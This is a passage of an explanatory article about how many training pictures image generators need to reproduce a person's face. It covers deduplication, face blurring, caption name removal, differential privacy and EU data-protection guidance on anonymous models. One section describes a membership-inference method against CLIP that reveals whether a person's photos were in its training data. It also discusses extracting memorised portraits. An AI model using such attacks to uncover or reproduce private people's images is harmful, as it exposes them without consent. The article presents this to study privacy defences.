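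To count a person's pictures, the researchers searched the captions for the name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. Because a caption can name someone who isn't in the picture, they used face recognition to compare each image with up to ten checked photographs of the person. On average, only 60% of the images showed the person or art style named in the caption. For names with more than 100,000 captions, they multiplied the number of captions by the share of downloaded images that showed the person.

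They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, 200 from each of five prompts such as "a photorealistic close-up photograph of" followed by the person's name. Each person's score was the average face similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs that best matched them.

Finally, they put the people in order of their picture counts and used a change-detection program, PELT, to find where the scores jumped. In its usual form, PELT cuts an ordered list into stretches so as to minimise

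Σ (sᵢ − average score in the stretch that contains i)² + β · (number of cuts)

where sᵢ is the score of person i and β is a penalty that discourages cuts for small fluctuations. Suppose six people score 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.26. Without a cut, the squared differences add up to 0.0736. A cut after the third person reduces them to 0.001, so the program makes it if β is less than 0.0726. Verma and colleagues took the picture count at the first cut as the threshold. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random subsets of the people and averaged the results:

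| Model | Collection searched | Threshold, celebrities | Threshold, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 |
| An earlier latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 |

These figures replace those Verma and colleagues gave in 2024, though some passages of the revised version still use the older ones. The older thresholds were 364 for celebrities and 234 for politicians with both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, and 527 and 369 with version 2.1. The order is the same in both versions, but the exact numbers depend on the analysis.

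The study's new table gives margins of only one to five pictures, which describe the precision of the average over 1,000 repetitions. Single repetitions varied much more. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the text gives a spread of 85 pictures for celebrities and 87 for politicians. For celebrities, "roughly 300 to 500" would be a fairer summary of the threshold than 399.

### Does the threshold match what people recognise?

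Verma and colleagues also checked the threshold against their volunteers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of generated pictures of 40 celebrities. Half the celebrities had fewer pictures than the threshold and half had more. If a rating of at least 3 counts as a successful likeness, the threshold matched the volunteers' ratings for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%).

That supports the general link between the number of pictures and likeness. It is weaker evidence for where the threshold lies, because the researchers chose the 40 at random from a list with picture counts ranging from zero to hundreds of thousands. Probably only a few had counts near 399, so a threshold of 250 or 600 might have matched the volunteers' judgments about as well.

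Some people got high scores even though few pictures of them were counted. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 pictures under that name and a score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. But she also appears in captions as Thandie Newton, and a search for that spelling found another 12,177 pictures. The researchers found alternative names for most of the people whose scores seemed too high for their counts. A low count for one spelling is therefore poor evidence that a model can't generate someone's likeness.

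Other people had many pictures but low scores, and group photographs explained about 20% of these cases. Of the 706 pictures of the celebrity Cacee Cobb, only six showed her alone. A picture of several people gives the model less information about which face belongs to the name. This may also explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did.

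The threshold is not a sharp boundary either. To test it, the researchers took ten politicians who had become prominent after LAION-2B's release and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each of them separately. They mixed between 50 and 800 pictures of the politician with random LAION images, to a total of 10,000, and ran through the set once. The average scores were:

| Pictures of the politician | Face similarity |
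|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.34 |

The researchers set a target score of 0.26 because that was the average for all politicians above the threshold in the original model. Reaching it took 250 pictures, close to their earlier estimate of 234 for the original model. But the scores rise gradually, with no jump at 250, and the biggest gain comes between 50 and 100 pictures. A target of 0.21 would have given a threshold of 200.

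The pictures also made up a much larger share of the training files in fine-tuning, where 250 pictures were one in 40, than in LAION-2B, where 234 pictures are about one in ten million. The match between 250 and 234 may therefore be partly luck. The experiment is still the best evidence that adding pictures of a person causes a better likeness, because the researchers changed the number of pictures themselves instead of comparing people who differ in many other ways.

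### Are repeated files as useful as different photographs?

The method assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally. It treats the lawyer, the novelist and the actor the same because each has 400 pictures, one more than the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1. The effect of deduplication on a likeness depends largely on whether this assumption holds.

The counts almost certainly include duplicates. Verma and colleagues describe filtering the files by caption and face but don't mention removing copies. LAION-2B contains about 700 million duplicates. If celebrities' files included duplicates at the same rate as the whole collection, 399 files would show about 280 different photographs. The true number could be much lower, because news sites and fan pages often copy celebrity portraits.

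Other gaps make the counts too low. Many links in LAION no longer work, and the researchers could download only 74% of the images they sought. If they didn't correct for this, a count of 399 corresponds to about 540 entries in the original list. They also missed pictures whose captions don't name the person. In a check of 100,000 random LAION images, they found 120 faces that matched one of ten very famous people, but captions named the person in only six of those cases. Unless many of the matches were false, searching by caption missed 95% of the pictures of these people. The researchers considered the loss small because even the worst case, Abraham Lincoln, involved only 0.051% of the 100,000 images, but that figure is a share of all images, not of the pictures of him. Pictures without a name probably do less to connect the face with that name, but they may still help the model learn the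 face.

Verma and colleagues tested the assumption that all pictures contribute equally by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 pictures of a politician, drawn at random from a larger pool. They did this 20 times for each of five politicians. The average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, and the standard deviation across the 20 runs was only 0.02 or 0.03. They took this small variation as support for the assumption.

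However, random sets of 400 would give similar scores even if individual pictures differed greatly in usefulness. If half the pool were excellent close-ups and half were useless blurs, nearly every set would contain about 200 of each. The sets also came from the same pool, so they probably shared many pictures. Most importantly, the test did not make the comparison needed here, between 400 different photographs and one photograph repeated 400 times.

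Verma and colleagues write in the 2024 version that not all images are equal, because people who appear mostly in close-ups get higher scores than people who appear mostly in crowds. They also list the diversity of a person's images as one factor that may affect likeness, but they did not vary it.

Another assumption is that two people with the same number of pictures would get about the same score. The researchers compared people whose picture counts differed by fewer than ten and found an average difference in score of 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. But the averages for art styles are negative, so positive and negative differences can cancel out. If one pair differs by +0.25 and another by −0.25, the average is zero even though neither pair has similar scores. Individual differences can be large, as they are between Thandiwe Newton and her neighbours in the list.

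Finally, a high score can come from either a new likeness or a copied portrait, because a copy also resembles the training photograph. Before deduplication, for example, the lawyer could score well just because the model copied his only portrait. The researchers reduced this problem by using prompts that differ from the training captions. But Ann Graham Lotz's name alone was enough to make Stable Diffusion return her portrait, so different wording doesn't always prevent copying. The imitation threshold therefore covers any reproduction of a person's identity, whether or not the model also copies a photograph.

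### Why does Stable Diffusion 2.1 have a higher threshold?

By these estimates, Stable Diffusion 2.1 needs more pictures of a person than version 1.1 to generate their likeness: 617 instead of 399 for celebrities, and 385 instead of 284 for politicians. The developers of version 2 deduplicated its training data, but these estimates alone don't show that deduplication caused the difference.

Deduplication could raise the threshold that Verma and colleagues measured, because they counted pictures in LAION-5B, which still includes duplicates that the model's developers removed before training. Suppose a celebrity needs 399 files in the actual training data. If deduplication removed about 35% of celebrities' files, they would have to count 617 in LAION-5B for 399 to remain. For politicians, the same calculation requires deduplication to remove about 26%. Both percentages are close to the share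 of duplicates in LAION-2B, so this explanation is at least numerically plausible.

If it were correct, it would also mean that repeated files help a model learn a face. Version 1.1 would be able to depict a celebrity with 500 listed files, many of them repeats, but version 2.1 would not. If only different photographs helped, and nothing else had changed between the versions, deleting the repeats would not affect the likeness and the threshold would be the same in both.

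But other things changed too, including how the developers selected the data, and LAION-5B adds captions in other languages. The latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M has an even higher threshold for both groups, although that dataset contained thousands of copies of some pictures, such as Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. So a model can probably have a threshold above 600 even if its training data wasn't thoroughly deduplicated.

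Verma and colleagues suggest that the main cause is the switch from CLIP to OpenCLIP as the text encoder. In their older estimates for politicians, the threshold was 234 for versions 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and 252 for version 1.2, compared with 369 for version 2.1. They think the similarity among the 1.x versions supports their explanation.

The models in the first series share an encoder, and all were trained on data without deduplication. Version 2 changed both, so either change could explain the higher threshold. The threshold is therefore only weak evidence that deduplication makes likenesses harder to generate.

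### What the text encoder has already learned

The encoder also matters because its developers train it on separate data. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million unpublished pairs of images and captions. Removing duplicates from LAION before training an image generator does not change what CLIP learned from those pairs.

CLIP can learn which face belongs to a name. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested this with a method they call an Identity Inference Attack. The tester needs several photographs of a person and the person's name, but no access to the model's parameters. For each photograph, CLIP chooses the best match among many captions that are identical except for the name. The tester repeats this with differently worded captions and, for each wording, takes the name chosen for most of the photographs as the prediction. If the prediction is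 correct for enough wordings, the tester concludes that CLIP's training data included the person.

CLIP makes each choice by computing the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and each caption's embedding, multiplying it by a fixed factor, and converting the results into probabilities. Suppose there are two names, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, and the factor is 100. The probability of the better match is then

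e²⁸ / (e²⁸ + e²⁵) ≈ 0.95

A small difference in similarity can thus produce a confident choice.

Hintersdorf and colleagues report that the attack identifies people in the training data with very high accuracy. One experiment used a CLIP model trained on 2.8 million image-text pairs, in which each person appeared only 75 times. That is far below the imitation thresholds, but choosing the right name for a given face is easier than generating the face from the name. Each person also made up a much larger share of the training data, about one in 37,000 pairs, compared with about one in 5.8 million for someone with 400 files in LAION-2B.

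The attack uses both of CLIP's networks, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text network, which can't produce a face. The generator's own image network still has to learn what the named person looks like. CLIP may make this easier if its training has already given the name a distinctive embedding, or placed it near words for the person's profession, age or appearance. The generator might then need fewer photographs of that person, and deduplicating its training data wouldn't remove this advantage.

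Some evidence suggests that prior learning in CLIP isn't essential. For the fine-tuning experiment, Verma and colleagues chose ten politicians who weren't in Stable Diffusion's training data and whom CLIP had probably encountered rarely, if at all. The politicians' scores still reached the target with about 250 pictures. The experiment did not include people whom CLIP had already learned but whose pictures were missing from the generator's data, so it can't show how much prior learning in CLIP helps.

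### The missing experiment

Existing experiments on duplicates do not measure whether generators reproduce a person's likeness. Yu et al. and Somepalli et al. compared whole images rather than faces, and Carlini et al. retrained their model on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are animals and vehicles.

*Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) reports an experiment on face recognition networks rather than image generators. The researchers removed near-duplicates from the training data, keeping one picture from each group, and compared this with removing pictures at random to separate the effect of losing repeats from the effect of having less data. They measured how well a network recognises faces and how efficiently it trains, so the results can't show whether a generator would still produce someone's likeness.

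The same comparison would be useful in the novelist's case. Deduplication reduces her 400 files to 40 different photographs. Picking 40 of the files at random would leave only about 26 different photographs on average, since the rest would be repeats. If a generator produced a better likeness after deduplication than after random removal, that would show that the variety of the photographs matters, not just the number of files.

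Researchers could adapt Verma and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment to test this. They would train on one photograph repeated 400 times, 40 photographs repeated ten times each, 400 different photographs, and 40 different photographs without repeats, using the same total number of files each time. They would measure identity reproduction by comparing the generated faces with photographs of the person kept out of training, and could use SSCD to measure photo reproduction in the same generated pictures.

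A larger test may not require new training. If the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 still have the two models they used to test near-deduplication, they could prompt each with the names of several hundred people and compare the faces. However, their loose search probably also deleted some photographs that weren't near-duplicates, so a weaker likeness in the model trained without near-duplicates could come from losing those photographs rather than the copies.

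### People with one widely copied portrait

Even without such an experiment, there are good reasons to expect deduplication to help people like the lawyer. If a person has n files showing d different photographs, perfect deduplication reduces the count from n to d. Suppose that files count equally and the threshold is T. The person then falls below the threshold if

d < T ≤ n

With a threshold of 399, this is true of both the lawyer and the novelist. If repeats contribute little to learning a face, deduplication barely helps the novelist, but it still helps the lawyer. The model no longer trains hundreds of times on his only portrait, so it is less likely to copy the portrait, and it has no other photographs of him from which to learn his face.

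The results for people with few pictures support this. The faces Stable Diffusion generated for celebrities with very few training files had close to zero similarity to the real people, and Carlini and colleagues could not extract any of 10,000 unusual pictures from the model. A larger model or longer training could weaken the protection, since Imagen copied pictures that appeared only once in its training data.

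Lotz's portrait is the kind of case where deduplication could help most. Nobody has reported how many other photographs of the people in the extracted pictures were in the training set, so it's unclear how many of those people were in the lawyer's position and how many were closer to the presenter's.

The benefit also depends on whether the developer searches for more than exact repeats. Carlini and colleagues note that developers commonly remove images only if both the web address and the caption are identical. The lawyer's portrait has 400 different addresses, so that check would leave all 400 files in the training set.

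## What would protect a person rather than a photograph?

Deduplication leaves all 400 of the actor's different photographs in the training set, so a developer who doesn't want a model to learn his face needs another method. The developer could limit how many pictures of each person the model trains on, blur faces, remove names from captions, or use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of individual records. Most of these methods depend on a program that can find faces or names among billions of files. Differential privacy can work without such a program, but it then gives the least protection to people with the most photographs.

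### Limiting the number of pictures of each person

A developer could limit the number of training images of each person by using the same face-recognition steps that researchers use to test for a likeness. A program would run them on every training image and group faces similar enough to belong to one person. The developer would then keep at most, say, 100 pictures from each group, or none for people who have asked to be left out.

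This search would find many files that a duplicate search misses. A mirrored portrait, a tight face crop and a shop picture with a new print all keep the face, so they should be grouped with the original. But the developer would still need to remove duplicates first, because the limit alone would leave the lawyer with 100 copies of his one portrait, which may be enough for a model to reproduce it. With duplicates removed, the lawyer would have one file, the novelist 40 and the actor 100.

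It is hard to say what limit on pictures per person would be low enough to prevent imitation. The imitation thresholds estimated for Stable Diffusion suggest a few hundred, but they are not sharp boundaries. A limit of 100 would probably make the actor's likeness less accurate without ensuring that it disappears. It would also apply to presidents and film stars, whom many users want to depict, unless the developer made exceptions.

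Grouping errors become serious at this scale. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. A face detector flagged about a quarter of a random sample of 100,000 images as containing a face. The same share of LAION-2B would be about 580 million images. A recognition program that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million would match each of those faces to about 580 other people. Union-find would then chain strangers into enormous groups, and the developer would keep 100 pictures from a group of thousands of people.

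A much stricter cut-off would avoid this but split one person's pictures into several groups. A woman's childhood pictures, profile shots and pictures in sunglasses might form five groups, which would leave her with up to 500 pictures. Very small faces may not match anything. Recognition networks also make more errors for some groups of people than for others, so the limit would not protect everyone equally.

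The search also requires computing a face embedding for everyone in the collection, including people who never asked for protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, biometric data used to identify a person belongs to the special categories of data. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in draft in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, restate that the law in principle prohibits processing such data. A developer needs a specific exception as well as an ordinary legal basis. The guidelines leave some room for sensitive data collected incidentally, but a deliberate face search across the whole collection would be hard to describe as incidental. Grouping faces without naming anyone may still count as identification, because the program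 works only if it can tell each person apart from everyone else.

Removing only the people who ask would still require the program to compare their photographs with every face in the collection. It would also help only those who know that their pictures are there, a weakness that Hong and colleagues see in opt-outs generally.

### Blurring faces

Blurring faces requires a program to detect them but not to identify anyone. CommonPool comes with the position of each face found by a detector called SCRFD, and the standard download program blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. In a test by CommonPool's makers, SCRFD had a recall of 91%, compared with 94% for Amazon's commercial service Rekognition.

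Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on their 100,000 images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face but SCRFD did not. They checked these by hand and found real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. For all of CommonPool, that implies the default settings leave human faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images. The true number is probably higher, since Rekognition misses faces too.

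Most of the missed faces covered less area than a 20-by-20-pixel square, so a model could learn little from them. But Hong and colleagues also found many high-quality pictures of people among the misses, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

The misses matter more for people who appear more often. SCRFD missed about one image for every 29 in which it found a face. At that rate, blurring would leave roughly 13 of the actor's 400 photographs unblurred, which is far below the estimated imitation thresholds. For Donald Trump, it would leave about 12,000 of the 362,000 pictures in LAION-2B. These figures assume that the detector misses everyone equally often, which is unlikely. The faces it missed were in darker pictures on average, and Rekognition estimated them to be younger.

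Blurring faces does more to prevent identity reproduction than photo reproduction. A model trained on 400 blurred copies of the lawyer's portrait could still reproduce the suit, the bookshelf and the tilt of the head, with a blur where his face was. Hair, clothes or a tattoo might still identify someone, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people remained identifiable after blurring. Models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could still predict race and gender better than chance, either from the rest of the picture or from faces the detector had missed.

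How much blurring faces would reduce image quality is less clear. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, reports that blurring faces hardly changed how accurately CLIP models classify pictures. A classifier can recognise a wedding even when the couple's faces are blurred, but a generator has to draw the faces, and one trained only on blurred faces would probably draw blurred faces.

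*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) tested diffusion models, treating blurred versions of the training images as public and the sharp details as private. One model trained only on the blurred images, and others started from that model and trained on the sharp images with privacy protection. All of them scored much worse on FID than an ordinary model, although the privately trained ones produced recognisable pictures. The experiment does not isolate the effect of blurring faces alone.

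A developer could leave the blurred areas out of the training loss, so that the model doesn't learn to draw the blur. The model would then need to learn faces from other images, such as artificial faces or photos of paid volunteers. Artificial faces are not always safe, because some collections reproduce people from the training data of the generator that made them.

### Removing names from captions

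Removing a person's name from the captions breaks the link between the name and the face. If the actor's 400 captions read "a man at a film premiere" instead of giving his name, a prompt with his name no longer leads the model to those pictures. The model still trains on his face, but as one example of a man at a premiere.

The replacement for the actor's name has to be general. If a program changed every mention of him to "Person 4821", that label would work as his name, much like the numbered labels in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and anyone who discovered it could use it to generate images of him.

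Names are also difficult to find. Hong and colleagues ran Microsoft's Presidio, a tool for detecting personal information, on a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text in 3.3 million images, but many of the detections were wrong. When the researchers searched for living people, they had to discard brands, fictional characters and historical figures by hand. An automatic filter that deleted these names too would stop users from asking for Peter Pan or George Washington. Even after a name is deleted from a caption, a captioning program could read it from a conference badge in the image and write it into the new caption.

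A caption often contains distinctive words besides the person's name. Without the name, the caption of the Lotz portrait would still begin "Living in the light with", and if few other captions contain that phrase, using it as a prompt could still reproduce the photograph. A person's job title or best-known role may also work almost as well as their name. Many LAION pictures of well-known people have no name in the caption.

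Removing names does not protect people whose faces appear without names, such as the shop models in template pictures. Anyone can also restore the link between a name and a face by fine-tuning an open model on captioned photographs of the person.

FLUX models are worse than some others at depicting celebrities, and some users suspect that Black Forest Labs removed names from the training captions. Alper and colleagues call this "informal community speculation" and mention machine-written captions as another possible explanation. Their test still distinguished real names from altered ones on both FLUX models, so the names affect the pictures. A text encoder trained on other data could also cause that difference, so the result neither confirms the suspicion nor rules it out.

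### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation may depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training procedure, which is random and outputs a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

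A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, no result can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. The same limit applies to anything people later do with the model, including prompting it.

Differential privacy protects individual records, and in image training a record is usually one image file. Suppose a woman has 50 photographs in the training set, and ε is 1 for each image. Removing one photograph can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e, so removing all 50 can change it by up to a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The guarantee for the woman herself is therefore only that ε is at most 50.

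To see what that means, suppose that a model trained without her pictures would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing her recognisable face for a certain prompt. The guarantee allows the following chances once her pictures are included:

| Photographs of her | ε for her as a person | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 5 | 148 in a million |
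| 10 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% (no limit) |

With 14 or more photographs, the guarantee allows the model to produce her face every time. A real model may reveal much less than this worst case, but the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The calculation assumes that δ is zero, but practical methods need a small positive δ, which also grows with the number of photographs.

Deduplication helps here because each copy of an image counts as a separate record. With ε = 1 per image, the lawyer's 400 copies give him a bound of 400, which is useless. A perfect duplicate search would reduce it to 1. The same search would reduce the novelist's bound from 400 to 40, which is still useless, and would leave the actor's at 400.

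A stronger version, user-level differential privacy, compares training sets that differ in all of one person's records. With an ε of 1 at this level, the woman would have the protection in the table's first row however many photographs of her were in the collection. It would limit both photo reproduction and identity reproduction. But the training program would need the photographs grouped by face, which brings errors and legal problems. The guarantee would not cover a photograph left out of her group, and a picture of five people would have to count towards all five.

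### The cost of private training

The usual method is DP-SGD, a private form of the ordinary training procedure. In each step, the program computes separately how each image would change the model's parameters. It shortens any change longer than a fixed length C, adds the changes together, adds random noise to every parameter, and then updates the model with the average:

update = (1/B) · [clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise]

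Here B is the number of images in the step and gᵢ is the change computed from image i. Clipping limits the influence of any single image, and the noise hides the remaining influence.

*Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) points out that the noise affects large models more. If the noise on each of Stable Diffusion's 890 million parameters has a standard deviation of C, the noise vector has a length of about C · √890,000,000, or roughly 29,800C. The changes from a batch of 2,048 images add up to at most 2,048C, so the noise is nearly 15 times as long as the signal. Much of the noise averages out over many steps, but each step also weakens the privacy guarantee. Developers therefore use fewer steps with very large batches. One group used 4,096 images per step even for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits.

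Researchers have found several ways to learn more from each training step. One early method, DPDM, mixes each picture with several noise patterns and averages the resulting changes before clipping them. This makes the changes more reliable without weakening privacy. Another, DP-Promise, counts the noise that diffusion training already adds to the pictures as part of the protection. DP-LDM works on compressed pictures and trains only some of the network's layers. Even so, *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (October 2026) still describes private diffusion training as demanding for high resolutions and large models. It proposes adding noise only to a small set of extra parameters, under a different definition of privacy.

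According to the practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the first private diffusion models were trained on the sensitive data from the start. Later methods train a model on a large public collection without privacy protection, then fine-tune it privately on the sensitive pictures. *DP-DocLDM* (2025) describes using this kind of private fine-tuning to produce artificial document scans at ε values of 1, 5 and 10.

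That approach suits a hospital with a private archive, but it does not protect the people in LAION-2B, because developers treat web photographs as public data in the first stage. If a developer trained a model on LAION-2B and then fine-tuned it privately on medical images, the guarantee would cover the patients but not the actor, the novelist or the lawyer. Protecting those three would require private training on the web collection, with a guarantee for each person.

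### When the user supplies the photograph

None of these measures stops someone from uploading a person's photograph to a model that edits pictures or makes new ones from a reference. The model takes the face from the upload, so it doesn't need to have learned it. *IDDM* (2026) describes separate defences, such as adding faint noise to photographs before posting them, which makes it harder to adapt a model to them or use one to edit them.

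Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) also examined such uploads in *Picture the Epsilon*. They studied when a number called epsilon (ε), calculated from the faces in generated pictures, is real evidence about differential privacy. Their study does not offer a way to make a model private. They tested four methods on artificial data for which the true ε was known. When it was 0, two methods still reported large values, one above 900. Only a classifier that the researchers had fixed in advance and tested on unused data gave a valid lower bound. Such a bound can show that a claimed guarantee is false, but a low result doesn't prove that the guarantee is true.

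Zareian Jahromi and colleagues then applied the methods to InstantID, which generates pictures from a reference face, and FaceFusion, which swaps one person's face into another person's picture. For typical pairs of people, a classifier could nearly always tell from the output which of the two was in the input, with median AUC values from 0.92 to 1.00. Even after five face swaps in a row, the output still contained measurable information about the person in the original picture. This is a reason for caution about replacing faces in training data instead of blurring them. The researchers stress that their test concerns one generated picture at a time, which is different from user-level privacy in training.

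### When is a model anonymous under EU law?

If removing duplicates made the finished model anonymous, the model itself would fall outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets a demanding test for anonymity. For any person whose data was used in training, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

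The EDPB's opinion lists measures that national authorities may consider, including the choice of sources, data minimisation, filtering, and privacy-preserving training such as differential privacy. The list does not mention deduplication, but it is open-ended, and deduplication could reasonably count as part of preparing the data. The EDPB also states that the presence or absence of any listed measure is not conclusive.

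Deduplication alone is very unlikely to meet this test. If typing the actor's name still produces his recognisable face, an ordinary query has revealed personal data about him. The words "any data subject" mean that a low average is not enough. For example, OpenAI's test found no copies, but that is weak evidence that one particular person's portrait is safe. The opinion adds that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Authorities may expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one available only to a company's staff. Differential privacy would be better evidence, but a guarantee per image would not meaningfully protect the actor.

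The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July 2026 and open for comments until 30 October, would update the older guidance on which the opinion partly relies. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) explains that data may count as anonymous if it passes three checks: no record can be isolated as one individual's, no record can be linked to the same person's record elsewhere, and no specific and meaningful inference can be drawn. Data that fails a check needs further assessment. A recognisable face would probably fail the second check, since someone could match it to a photograph on the person's own website. According to Mondaq's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026), the draft implies that deleting names and other identifiers will rarely be enough to make data anonymous.

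A model that isn't anonymous can still be lawful, but its developer has to comply with the GDPR. Private companies often rely on their legitimate interest in developing the model, which they must balance against the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB's draft on scraping says that measures against memorisation and regurgitation can count in the developer's favour in that balance, and deduplication is such a measure.
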